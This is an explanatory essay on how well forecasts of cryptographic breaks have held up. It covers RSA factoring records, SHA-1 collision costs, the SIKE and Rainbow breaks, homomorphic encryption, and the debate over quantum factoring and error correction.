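Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit number, RSA-260, on 3 September 2026. He used the number field sieve with software rewritten for graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the job took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and AI coding agents helped write and tune the software.

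The record may already be slightly higher. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026) reports that Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 the same month with help from the company's AI model Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips. RSA-896 is only ten digits longer than RSA-260, because it is named for its length in bits and RSA-260 for its length in digits. The claim needs better confirmation than one minor website, but even a 270-digit record would be about twelve years behind Brent's line, which reaches 407 digits by September 2026.

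Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would take about ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260. All these figures leave out quantum computers and unpublished results, including any that intelligence agencies have kept secret.

### Why the trend held and then failed

A calculation in Brent's paper may help explain what went wrong. He found that faster chips alone would add three or four digits a year to the record, while his line implied six or seven. The rest had to come from better methods or more machines. Brent doubted that the recent improvements in methods would be repeated, though he added that they are very hard to anticipate.

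For another decade the record stayed on the trend line, largely because people were willing to use far more computing. The 155-digit factorisation of 1999 would have taken a single processor of the time about 20 years. The 232-digit one in 2009 took almost 2,000 processor-years, about a hundred times as much, on faster processors. The 250-digit one in 2020 took about 2,700, only about a third more. AI Impacts found that the record rose smoothly by about six digits a year between 1988 and 2009, while the computing used for each record grew ten-thousand-fold. Since 2009 the record has risen by less than two digits a year.

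People had less reason to keep increasing the effort they put into factoring. RSA Security withdrew its prizes in 2007, and the security industry was already giving up 1024-bit keys, which have 309 digits. Individual cores, the separate processors on a modern chip, were also improving more slowly than before, and nobody had published a better general method than the number field sieve. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) estimates that factoring a 1024-bit number would take 500,000 to a million core-years. That is at least 180 times the computing time used for the 2020 record, so it isn't surprising that nobody has done it.

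Brent's formula therefore assumed both that computers would improve and that people would keep caring about factoring records. A forecaster who extrapolates from past records should ask who will pay for the next one. Interest can also return, as it seems to have done in 2026. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 250-digit record, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as that record did. Lu says that he cut the computing needed for the most demanding stage to about a tenth of what the best publicly known methods require.

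### The price of a SHA-1 collision

A forecast of what a break would cost avoids some of this trouble, because it doesn't depend on whether anybody pays for one. Schneier's *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, published in October 2012, includes such a forecast by Jesse Walker, a researcher at Intel.

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. Websites and software companies relied on it for digital signatures, because signing the fingerprint is quicker than signing the file. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. A forger who has a collision between a harmless file and a harmful one can get the harmless file signed and attach the signature to the harmful file.

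Walker assumed that an attack by Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, would need 2^60 SHA-1 operations. Each operation took about 2^14 processor cycles, so a collision would take 2^74 cycles. A typical server could run about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack would need 2^13, or 8,192, servers for a year. At Amazon's lowest price of four cents an hour, or about $350 a year, renting them would cost about $2.8m. Walker then assumed that the price of computing would halve every 18 months.

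In the table, the forecasts for 2017 and 2020 are interpolated from his figures for 2018 and 2021, which were $173,000 and $43,000:

| Year | Walker's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (estimate) |
| 2017 | about $275,000 | about $110,000 (first collision) |
| 2020 | about $70,000 | $11,000 (estimate) |

Security Affairs' *Cost of Breaking SHA-1 decreases due to a new Collision Attack* compares the forecast with the 2015 estimate, which came from researchers who had moved the attack to graphics cards and improved the attack itself. Walker had left out graphics cards, and Infowarrior's *SHA1 crypto algorithm underpinning Internet security could fall by 2018* quotes his warning that the need to replace SHA-1 was therefore "probably more urgent" than his figures suggested. In Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*, Schneier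 said the old forecast had allowed for faster computers but not for better attacks, which he called unpredictable.

In February 2017 a team from CWI and Google produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Methics' *SHA-1 Hash Collision Demonstrated* notes that the cost matched the 2015 estimate. The team's figure of $110,000 assumed renting the cheapest machines when demand was low. The team calculated that the main stage would have cost $560,000 at Amazon's normal prices. The attack took about 2^63 operations, eight times as many as Walker had assumed, so his forecast came as close as it did partly because two errors offset each other.

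In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin carried out a more powerful attack, in which the forger can choose different beginnings for the two files. Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020) gives the attack's theoretical cost as $45,000, alongside Walker's figure of $43,000 for 2021. The two figures are close by coincidence, because Walker forecast the price of an ordinary collision, which Leurent and Peyrin put at $11,000.

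The forecast for 2020 was about six times too high, which is an error of about four years at Walker's rate of progress. That is good for a rough calculation, but he could make the forecast only because other people had already found most of the attack. Finding a collision by trial and error would take about 2^80 operations, and until 2005 nobody had published a better method for the full version of SHA-1. By 2012 new ideas had reduced the estimate to about 2^60 operations, a million times fewer. Cheaper computing alone would have taken 30 years to reduce the cost of an attack by the same factor.

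### SIKE and Rainbow

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose post-quantum replacements for RSA and similar systems. In 2022 researchers broke two of the leading candidates using ordinary computers.

SIKE was a way for two computers to agree on a secret key. It came from a 2011 design by David Jao and Luca De Feo that uses elliptic curves, equations whose solutions can be added together by a fixed rule. Each computer took a secret path from a public starting curve to a second curve, then published that second curve. Working out the path from the two curves seems to be very hard. But to arrive at the same key, each computer also had to publish where its path sent certain points on the starting curve.

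At the end of July 2022, weeks after NIST chose SIKE for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to use these extra points to recover the path one step at a time. They relied on a 1997 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani about combining two curves. Running on a single processor core, their attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour and the largest in less than a day.

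Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the Rainbow signature scheme in 2005. Forging a signature required solving a large set of quadratic equations in many unknowns. The signer could solve them easily because the equations had a hidden layered structure. In February 2022, when Rainbow was one of three finalists for NIST's signature standard, Ward Beullens published an attack that exploited the layers. It recovered the secret key for the smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

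Cryptographers had therefore studied SIKE's design for 11 years and Rainbow for 17. Breaking the smallest version of SIKE was supposed to be about as hard as trying 2^128 keys. The largest computations academics had carried out by then took around 2^65 operations. If computing had kept getting cheaper at Walker's rate, closing that gap would have taken more than ninety years.

There had been some warnings. In 2017 Christophe Petit used the extra points to break unusual variants of SIKE's design, and in 2020 Beullens published improved attacks on Rainbow. A careful reader could have concluded that SIKE's extra points and Rainbow's layers were the places to look for weaknesses. That would have been a good reason to distrust both schemes, but it would not have shown when they would be broken. Kani's theorem, which was used to break SIKE, had been available for 14 years before anybody proposed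 SIKE's design.

Forecasts based only on factoring records can also miss a new attack that avoids factoring. Atkins and colleagues noted in 1994 that reading an RSA message might not require factoring, although nobody had published a faster way. In September 2026 researchers in California and France described how to forge signatures made with a 1024-bit RSA key without factoring it. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that this takes 2^65 operations, compared with 2^80 for factoring. Xakep reports that the researchers carried out the attack with about 1,380 core-years of computing. Most uses of RSA are not in danger, because an attacker must first get a device holding the key to process a huge number of chosen inputs without the padding that most systems add.

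### Computing on encrypted data

New ideas have also let cryptographers build things they previously could not. If you multiply two numbers encrypted with the basic form of RSA, you get the encryption of their product. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a system could allow every kind of calculation on encrypted data, which is now called fully homomorphic encryption. A hospital could then send encrypted records to another company's computers, and the company could return an encrypted answer without being able to read the records.

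Other researchers broke several of the systems that the 1978 paper had suggested. A system that can add and multiply without limit can do any calculation. By 2005 one of the best designs allowed unlimited additions but only one multiplication, and many cryptographers doubted that anyone would find a complete solution.

In 2009, Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, found a way to run any calculation on encrypted data. His system hides each value by adding a small random error, or noise. Every calculation increases the noise, and eventually there is too much to recover the answer. Decrypting the value and encrypting it again would remove the accumulated noise, but would also reveal the value to the computer doing the work. Gentry instead gave that computer an encrypted copy of the secret key and had it run the decryption procedure on data that stayed encrypted. The result is a new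 encryption of the same value with less noise. If a system can handle its own decryption procedure and one more operation, it can repeat this step, called bootstrapping, for as long as the calculation lasts.

A trend line would not have helped predict this in 2008, because nobody had a working system whose speed they could measure. After 2009 forecasters had something to extrapolate from. Gentry estimated that a Google search with encrypted keywords would take about a trillion times as much computing as a normal one. In 2009 Schneier wrote that under Moore's law, the regular doubling of what fits on a chip, such a search would take 40 years to become as efficient as an ordinary search was then. He thought even that was optimistic.

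Some of the improvement since then has come much faster. In 2011 Gentry and Shai Halevi needed about half an hour for one bootstrapping step in the largest version of their program. In 2016 another group did it in less than a tenth of a second, using a different system. The two steps are not exactly equivalent, but the time fell by a factor of about 18,000. Faster chips would explain only about a factor of ten over those five years, so most of the gain must have come from better designs.

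Homomorphic encryption is now practical for small, fixed tasks. Since 2024 Apple has used it to let iPhones look up unknown callers without revealing the number to the server, and Microsoft's Edge browser uses it to check whether passwords have leaked. Engineers can often design such tasks to finish before the noise grows too large, so they don't need bootstrapping. Ordinary programs still run at least thousands of times slower on encrypted data, and nobody yet runs a whole office system or a large AI model this way at normal speed.

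### Counting new ideas

In these cases, forecasters could often predict what more computing power would achieve over the next five to ten years, provided that people kept paying for it, but not what new ideas would achieve. Rivest's estimate failed within 17 years because of methods that nobody had thought of in 1977. Any estimate for SIKE based on the attacks known in 2021 would also have failed because of new methods.

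SIKE and Rainbow are well known because they failed, so they don't show how often such surprises happen. RSA has lasted almost fifty years without a comparable break. The 69 designs that NIST accepted in 2017 for the first round of its competition are a fairer sample. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein reported in 2023 that nearly half had turned out to be weaker than they were supposed to be. Someone who knew how often new designs fail could have predicted that many of the 69 would fail, but not which ones or when.

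That rate may not last, because AI systems have started to find attacks too. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed an attack, found with one of its Claude models, on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. In November it published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), one cryptographer who had reviewed the November result called it a theoretical surprise, although the attack requires far too many resources to threaten the standards in use. If AI makes it easier to find new ideas for attacks, Bernstein's count will underestimate how often new designs fail.

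## Why has quantum factoring barely advanced while quantum computers have?

The largest number a quantum computer has factored, on the most generous honest count, is 15, a record that has stood since 2001. In those 25 years engineers have made qubits far more reliable and have learned to correct some of their errors. Sceptics conclude from the factoring record that quantum computers are not making progress. Many people who work on the machines think the size of the number factored is the wrong measure of progress, and much of their case is arithmetic that anyone can check.

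### The sceptics' graph

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, makes the sceptics' case most bluntly in his slides *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks* (2024). He plots the numbers that ordinary computers have factored, which have risen steadily enough to extrapolate. For quantum computers he has only two points, 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, because an attempt on 35 in 2019 failed. He draws a straight line through them and concludes that quantum computers might match today's ordinary computers in about two thousand years. Even that estimate is generous, since 15 has four binary digits and 21 has five. At one more digit every eleven years, RSA-2048 would be more than 20,000 years away.

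Gutmann's line is a joke, but he seriously argues that the true number of points is zero. In his view, every quantum factoring so far has either used a number chosen to be easy or relied on knowing the answer beforehand.

His paper with Neuhaus gives examples. In 2024 researchers claimed to have factored 2048-bit numbers with a machine made by the company D-Wave. The two primes in each number differed by only 2 or 6, which makes them easy to find. For example, adding 1 to 143 gives 144, which is 12 squared, so the factors are 12 − 1 and 12 + 1, or 11 and 13. Gutmann and Neuhaus used the same trick on all ten of the 2048-bit numbers, and by their count a home computer from 1981 would need about 16 seconds for each. No sensible program would generate an RSA key like this. Researchers had also claimed a quantum factoring of 143 in 2012, and a group extended that result to 56,153 two years later.

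Gutmann compares quantum code-breaking with Schwerer Gustav, a German railway gun of the Second World War that weighed 1,350 tons and took thousands of men to bring into action. Its crew fired thirteen shots at one fort near Sevastopol and missed every time. The comparison supports his complaint that security engineers neglect ordinary attacks in favour of glamorous ones. But the gun did fire, so the comparison has no bearing on whether anyone can build a quantum computer.

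He expects people to object that he is measuring the wrong thing, and he suspects they just want a measure that goes up. He is right to distrust the most popular one, the number of qubits, because a thousand unreliable qubits can be less useful than a hundred reliable ones. A better measure would have to be something that factoring has been shown to require.

### Factoring with a coin

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, you pick a number such as 2 and keep multiplying by it, writing down only the remainder after dividing by 15. The results are 2, 4, 8, 1 and then 2, 4, 8, 1 again, so the pattern has a period of four. The number halfway through the pattern is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For 21, the pattern is 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1. The number halfway through is 8, and its neighbours are 7, which is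 a factor of 21, and 9, which shares the other factor, 3, with 21. Some starting numbers don't work, so you may have to try another. For a number as large as RSA-2048, the period is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to find, so this step needs a quantum computer.

Starting with 8 instead of 2 is an easy way to cheat when factoring 21, because the pattern is then just 8, 1, 8, 1. Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013), in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer*, showed that every product of two different odd primes has a starting number with a period of two, and that two qubits are then enough. But they calculated that starting number from the factors. Telling someone to start with 8 effectively gives them the answer, since 8 − 1 is 7, a factor of 21.

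When the period is two, the quantum computer's output is as random as a coin toss, so Smolin and colleagues replaced the computer with a penny. They tossed it twenty times and "factored" RSA-768, the 232-digit number whose factoring set the 2009 record. They recommended judging factoring experiments by the length of the period found, not the size of the number.

The 2012 factoring of 21 was less extreme, but it had the same weakness. The experimenters started with 4, whose successive powers leave remainders of 4, 16 and 1 when divided by 21. They used one qubit and one three-level element, although the general method needs about ten qubits. Craig Gidney, who designs quantum algorithms at Google, doesn't count this result, or any other claim to have factored 21 that he knew of in August 2025. His *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025) explains that the experimenters used information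 equivalent to the factors to avoid the multiplications, which are the hard part. The 2026 claim fails for the same reason.

Gidney counts the factoring of 15, because the shortcuts for 15 are available whichever starting number you choose. Gutmann doesn't, because the experimenters already knew the answer. The machine that factored 15 in 2001 also relied on the magnetism of atomic nuclei, a technology that was known to scale badly and that some physicists hardly consider quantum. As an alternative, Gidney offers a 2015 experiment that factored 15 with trapped ions.

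### Why 21 is so much harder than 15

A quantum computer runs a circuit, a fixed series of operations called gates. The most demanding gates are the entangling ones, which make the state of one qubit depend on another. When Gidney asks people to guess how much larger the circuit for factoring 21 is than the circuit for factoring 15, they tend to say a quarter larger, or perhaps twice as large. The circuit that factored 15 in 2001 had about twenty entangling gates. His circuit for factoring 21 has 2,405, more than a hundred times as many.

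To find the period, Shor's algorithm does a series of multiplications, each of which depends on the state of a control qubit. There are two for every binary digit of the number to be factored, so eight for 15 and ten for 21. Each multiplier is the square of the one before, again keeping only the remainder. Starting from 2, they are:

| Number | Multipliers |
|---|---|
| 15 | 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
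| 21 | 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4 |

Six of the eight multiplications needed to factor 15 are by 1, so the machine can skip them. The first multiplication takes very little work for both 15 and 21, because it always starts from the value 1 and so has only two possible results. This leaves one full multiplication for 15 and nine for 21.

The circuit for factoring 15 also needs unusually few operations. In binary, 15 is 1111, so to double a four-digit number and take the remainder after dividing by 15, you move its leftmost digit to the right-hand end. To multiply by 4, you do this twice. For example, 7 is 0111, which becomes 1101, or 13, the remainder when you divide 28 by 15. A quantum computer can do this multiplication with two qubit swaps.

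Nothing similar works for 21. The best circuit Gidney knows for multiplying by 4 uses 41 Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit only if two others are both 1. Multiplying by 16 takes the same number, because it undoes multiplying by 4. Nine multiplications therefore take 369 Toffoli gates, or 2,214 entangling gates at six per Toffoli. Another 191 simpler gates bring the total to 2,405.

Gidney thinks even this comparison understates the difficulty of factoring 21, because his colleagues ran intensive computer searches to shrink the circuit. With the amount of optimisation that would be realistic for large numbers, he expects the circuit for 21 to be about 500 times as large as the one for 15. A machine also needs a lower error rate to run more gates. Achieving this with error correction might take a hundred times as many qubits, and he suggests that factoring 21 could then require ten thousand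 times the resources of factoring 15.

His argument explains why the record stood still, but it doesn't show that the machines were improving in the meantime. It also makes factoring 21 a poor milestone. If each gate failed one time in a thousand, a run of 2,405 gates would finish without a failure about one time in eleven, so someone may factor 21 fairly soon. Gutmann himself quotes an observation that Shor's algorithm succeeds quickly on small numbers however badly the machine works, because even random output soon leads to the factors. An honest factoring of 21 would therefore be weak evidence that anyone could factor a large number.

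### How error correction works

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that factoring a number with n binary digits takes about 0.3 × n³ Toffoli gates, or 2.6 billion for RSA-2048. A later design in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) needs fewer logical qubits but 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. No physical qubit is reliable enough to run billions of gates.

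Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who counted the broken post-quantum designs, uses a Wi-Fi signal to explain the remedy in *As expensive as a plane flight* (2025). If you send every bit three times, the receiver can keep whichever value appears most often. If noise flips one bit in a hundred, the result is wrong only when at least two of the three copies flip, which happens about three times in ten thousand.

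Engineers can't simply copy a qubit, and reading it destroys its blend of 0 and 1. The surface code, the most thoroughly tested error-correction method on superconducting machines, spreads one logical qubit over a square grid of physical ones. Extra qubits between them repeatedly check whether neighbouring qubits still match, without revealing what those neighbours store. An ordinary computer uses the results to work out where errors probably occurred.

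The size of the code is its distance, d. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors and uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Fowler and Gidney (2018), in *Low overhead quantum computation using lattice surgery*, give an approximation for how often the logical qubit fails in each round of checks, where p is the error rate of the physical operations:

logical error = 0.1 × (p / 1%)^((d+1)/2)

For d = 25 the exponent is 13. If p is 0.5%, the logical error is 0.1 × 0.5¹³, or about 1 in 100,000. If p is 0.1%, it is 0.1 × 0.1¹³, or 1 in 10¹⁴. The table shows how this depends on the size of the code:

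| Distance | Physical qubits | p = 1% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 7 | 97 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 15 | 449 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in a billion |
| 25 | 1,249 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 100 trillion |

At an error rate of exactly 1%, adding qubits does not help. Above 1%, a larger code is worse than a small one, because the extra qubits introduce more errors than the code can remove. Engineers call this error rate the threshold, and 1% is a round number for it. Simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) put it at 0.7 to 0.8%, and the exact value depends on the kind of noise and on the software that interprets the checks.

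Below the threshold, small improvements in the hardware make logical qubits much more reliable. Between the last two columns, the physical operations become five times as reliable and the largest logical qubit about a billion times as reliable. With one error in 100,000, a run of 6.5 billion gates would contain tens of thousands of errors, and the answer would be worthless. With one in 10¹⁴, the machine would have a fair chance of finishing, even though more than a thousand logical qubits have to survive every round of checks, even when idle.

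A machine could therefore progress most of the way from the third column of the table to the last without factoring any notable number. Gutmann's graph would be flat during this period whether the project was about to succeed or fail.

### What the machines have achieved

Gidney recommends watching whether surface codes become more reliable as they get larger. This is a good component measure because adding more physical qubits can't hide their poor quality. If the qubits are too error-prone, a larger code is less reliable than a smaller one.

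Until 2024 no group had clearly passed this test. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI and its collaborators compared codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a processor with 105 qubits. Each increase in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, and at distance 7 the rate was 0.143% per round, or about 1 in 700. The logical qubit kept its information 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

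The approximation gives a reduction of about a factor of two per step when the physical error rate is 0.5%, so Google's machine was below the threshold but not far below it. The team calculated that reaching an error rate of one in a million would take a code of distance 27, which uses 1,457 physical qubits for a single logical qubit. If the physical operations were twice as reliable, the same code's error rate would be about ten thousand times lower. Many useful calculations need an error rate below one in ten billion, which is more than ten million times lower than that of the 2024 logical qubit.

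Others have since repeated the basic result. *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) lists further demonstrations below the threshold, some with atoms instead of superconducting circuits. Aaronson, who had expected steady progress, thought the 2025 hardware results met or exceeded his expectations. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, he counts several kinds of machine whose two-qubit gates now work more than 99.9% of the time. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (October 2026) reported that larger codes also did better on an IBM processor that outside users can reach over the internet. This result came from selected patches of the chip, so it doesn't show that the whole processor is equally good.

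These experiments mostly tested memory, meaning how long a logical qubit keeps what it stores. Factoring also requires gates between logical qubits, and several groups turned to these in 2026. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) used lattice surgery, which joins neighbouring patches of the grid and separates them again. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) appeared in October.

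Results for logical gates are less advanced than those for memory. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) measured three kinds of logical gate at distance 3, the smallest useful code size, and simulated them at larger sizes. In the simulations, larger codes did not clearly improve the gates at the processor's present error rates, but they did when every physical error was half as likely.

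The sceptics are right that none of this is factoring. But quantum engineers have a formula that relates their error rates to the length of the calculation they could run, and the measured rates have been falling. Gutmann's comparison of such incremental results to 2,000 years of research into what happened to a lost Roman legion is therefore unfair, because the historians can't measure how much closer they are to an answer.

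### The Moon and the bomb

Bernstein answers Gutmann with a comparison. He imagines a critic in the 1950s who plots the height of every landing so far, all of them on Earth, and extends the line to predict that reaching the Moon will take thousands of years. The Soviet probe Luna 2 crashed into the Moon in 1959, and Apollo 11 landed people there ten years later. The graph of landing heights gave no sign of this beforehand, but graphs of rocket power and steering accuracy would have shown the progress. For quantum computers, *As expensive as a plane flight* proposes tracking the number of qubits and their reliability instead. Bernstein predicts a long series of factorings of tiny numbers, then suddenly a 1024-bit number and soon afterwards RSA-2048.

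Aaronson makes the same point with his comparison to the Manhattan Project in 1944. He also imagines a critic dismissing the Apollo programme in 1967 because it has not taken anyone even a tenth of the way to the Moon. A commenter on Aaronson's post explained what these projects have in common. A rocket needs stable combustion before it can climb a hundred metres, and an atomic bomb needs a correctly shaped shock wave, even if it has enough uranium or plutonium. Engineers had to control these processes before they had any result to show, just as they must control the error rate in quantum computers.

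The resemblance is real, but the comparisons suggest a more abrupt arrival than the arithmetic does. Unlike a nuclear explosion, factoring has no minimum size. Gidney and Ekerå's formula gives a whole range of targets between 21 and RSA-2048, although it was meant for large numbers and is only a rough guide to the smaller ones:

| Number to factor | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|
| 21 | 369 |
| 128-bit number | about 630,000 |
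| 256-bit number | about 5 million |
| 1024-bit number | about 320 million |
| RSA-2048 | about 2.6 billion |

The sceptics Gutmann and Neuhaus have already proposed a test at two of these sizes, 128 and 256 bits. A third party would multiply two random primes to make a number of either size, throw away the primes and give the experimenters only the product. The experimenters would have to factor ten such numbers without first converting the problem into an easier one. An ordinary computer can factor these numbers fairly easily, so passing the test would not break any codes, but it would be hard to cheat.

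The warning this test gives would depend on how quickly builders scale up their machines. In Gidney and Ekerå's design, the number of logical qubits grows in proportion to the length of the number being factored, so RSA-2048 needs sixteen times as many as a 128-bit number. Each logical qubit would also have to be more reliable, which might take two or three times as many physical qubits. By this rough estimate, RSA-2048 needs around forty times as much hardware as the sceptics' smaller target. If builders doubled the size of their machines every year, they would reach RSA-2048 about five years after the smaller target. If a company went directly from a small prototype to a full-sized machine, there might be no warning.

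Among intermediate targets, Bernstein calls a 1024-bit key a "mini-Moon" and says that certain short keys in elliptic-curve cryptography are closer still. He would prefer one of these short keys for the first public demonstration, because organisers can set the problem so that nobody knows the answer. His prediction of a sudden jump from tiny numbers to 1024 bits assumes that nobody will attempt anything in between. That assumption may be right, since builders have little to gain from factoring a number that a laptop can factor.

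The historical projects also had visible intermediate results, if one looked at the right thing. Fermi's reactor was running two years before Aaronson's imaginary critic complains that there has been no explosion, although few people were allowed to know about the reactor. Unmanned probes had landed softly on the Moon by 1967. The closest equivalent in quantum computing is probably Google's 2024 result, which showed that the basic process works on a small scale. The bomb followed the reactor by less than three years, but nuclear physics gives no reason to expect the same interval in quantum computing.

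### Could noise defeat error correction?

The Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai has a more serious objection than the factoring record, because it concerns error correction itself. A majority vote works only if the copies fail separately. If three copies are each wrong 1% of the time but always go wrong together, the vote is also wrong 1% of the time, and three thousand copies would do no better.

Kalai conjectures that quantum computers will suffer from errors of this kind. In 2013 slides that Bernstein quotes, Kalai argues that the noise depends systematically on what the machine is doing, and that errors will become synchronised when many qubits are highly entangled. If so, the logical error rate would stop falling at some level, however many physical qubits engineers added. The table of error rates above would be wrong for large codes, and the factoring record would stay flat permanently.

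Bernstein replies that one could say the same of Wi-Fi. Radio noise might somehow spoil exactly the bits the receiver needs for its vote, but we would want to know how before taking this seriously. He has looked for Kalai's explanation of why this would happen to quantum error correction and no other kind, and hasn't found one. He also points out that Kalai's conjecture doesn't specify the level at which errors would stop falling. Google's result is compatible with the conjecture as long as that level is below the error rate Google reached.

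Google's data partly support the worry, though not Kalai's theory. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reports that when physical error rates changed, logical error rates responded about 80% as strongly as the ideal formula predicts, perhaps because some errors were correlated. To look for rarer problems, the team also ran a simpler code, which protects against only one type of error at a time but can reach much lower error rates. Its error rate stopped falling at about one in ten billion. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the team did not know why.

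An earlier Google processor had hit a similar limit at about one in a million, because high-energy particles struck it about every ten seconds. Engineers largely removed that limit by redesigning part of the circuit. This supports the view that correlated errors are a series of separate faults that people can find and fix, though the evidence is weaker because no one has yet explained the hourly bursts.

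Aaronson writes that with each new experiment he wonders less whether Kalai was right. He also told a commenter that circuits with thousands of operations had revealed no new kinds of error. Gidney, who is if anything more confident than Aaronson, warned him in the same discussion not to rely on this. The surface code in Google's experiment failed about once in 700 rounds, so an extra failure every million rounds would have been hard to notice, and one every ten billion even harder.

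Gidney proposes to declare victory over Kalai when a machine makes only one error in 10¹² basic logical operations, which he thinks is more than 90% likely to happen before 2030. At that rate, ordinary failures would be so rare that unexpected ones would be obvious. Google's processor completes a round of checks in 1.1 microseconds, so 10¹² rounds would take about 13 days. If each operation took one round, a logical qubit that met Gidney's standard would fail about once on average in that time, but bursts like the ones Google found could hit it about 300 times.

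## How have forecasts of quantum code-breaking fared?

Gidney's forecast about error rates will be easy to check because it includes a specific number and year. Sceptics complain that quantum forecasters have set dates before and keep postponing them. According to a popular saying, useful quantum computers are always ten years away. If that were true of past forecasts, it would be a good reason to discount present ones.

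### "Always ten years away"

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov made a version of this claim in a 2018 article, "The Case Against Quantum Computing". He wrote that optimistic experts expected useful machines in five to ten years, that cautious experts expected them in twenty to thirty, and that people had been making similar predictions for twenty years. He gave no examples, so Bernstein wrote to him to ask for some. Bernstein recounts the exchange in *As expensive as a plane flight*.

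Dyakonov replied by citing one example, a research roadmap from 2002. Its goal for 2012 was to have several kinds of quantum hardware complex enough to serve as test-beds, on which researchers could study questions of design and programming. That is much less than a useful computer, and the roadmap described the goal as "a desired outcome, not a prediction".

This doesn't prove the saying false. Some founders have probably told investors that a useful machine was ten years away, and *Timelines*, an online introduction to the field, says that past predictions "often proved inaccurate". But a fair test would need an unselected set of dated forecasts, and Dyakonov didn't offer one. Few people have recorded forecasts with both years and probabilities, and most of those forecasts are not due yet.

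### One chance in seven

In 2015 Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, estimated a one in seven chance that somebody would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and a one in two chance by 2031. As 2026 ends, nobody has publicly broken it or come close.

Mosca's forecast has not failed, because he thought that no break was six times as likely as a break. If a sceptic had said in 2015 that there was no chance of a break, the sceptic would have given the actual outcome a probability of 1, compared with Mosca's 6/7. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7 to 6 in the sceptic's favour. A reader who had found them equally credible should now favour the sceptic by only 54% to 46%.

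The decade without a break should still have lowered Mosca's forecast for 2031. His figures implied a chance of 1/2 − 1/7, or 5/14, that the break would come between 2027 and 2031. With the earlier years ruled out, that becomes 5/14 divided by 6/7, or 5/12. If he had learned nothing else since 2015, his 50% should have fallen to about 42%. Even if 2031 also passes without a break, the likelihood ratio against him will be only 2 to 1. His two numbers are too few to show whether he is a good forecaster, as is Fermi's ten per cent.

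Forecasts about the near future are easier to get right. According to The Quantum Insider's *Manifold Markets’ 2026 Quantum Computing Predictions* (2025), people betting on the prediction site Manifold doubted that quantum computers would outperform ordinary ones in cryptography during 2026. They seem to have been correct, but this was easy to predict because the best processors had only hundreds of physical qubits.

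Mosca's forecast would come true even if whoever broke RSA-2048 kept it secret, as an intelligence agency that could read other countries' messages would want to do. In a 2023 essay, Edward Parker argued that the public would probably find out anyway. A draft of Google's first claim to have outperformed ordinary computers had leaked early. A secret project would need to compete with more than a billion dollars of public investment, and leading researchers would give it away if they stopped publishing in journals. The machine might also be hard to hide. Parker estimated that it could draw 125 megawatts, about as much as a Boeing 747 in flight.

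Bernstein answers these reasons in turn. The leaked paper was meant for publication, whereas an American who discloses classified cryptographic information can go to prison for ten years. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had a budget of about $10 billion a year even fifteen years ago, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed an $80m programme that included work on quantum attacks. At least one leading researcher has already stopped publishing attacks. Don Coppersmith, who made an important early improvement to Shor's algorithm, did so more than twenty years ago when he moved to an institute controlled by the NSA. As for electricity, an eight-hour attack would use as much energy as one long flight.

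Bernstein's median estimate is that attackers are three years ahead of the public, though one year or five wouldn't surprise him. He makes a good case that a project could stay secret, but not that one has succeeded. The public machines are so far from the target that a three-year lead might well not be enough to reach it.

### The yearly survey

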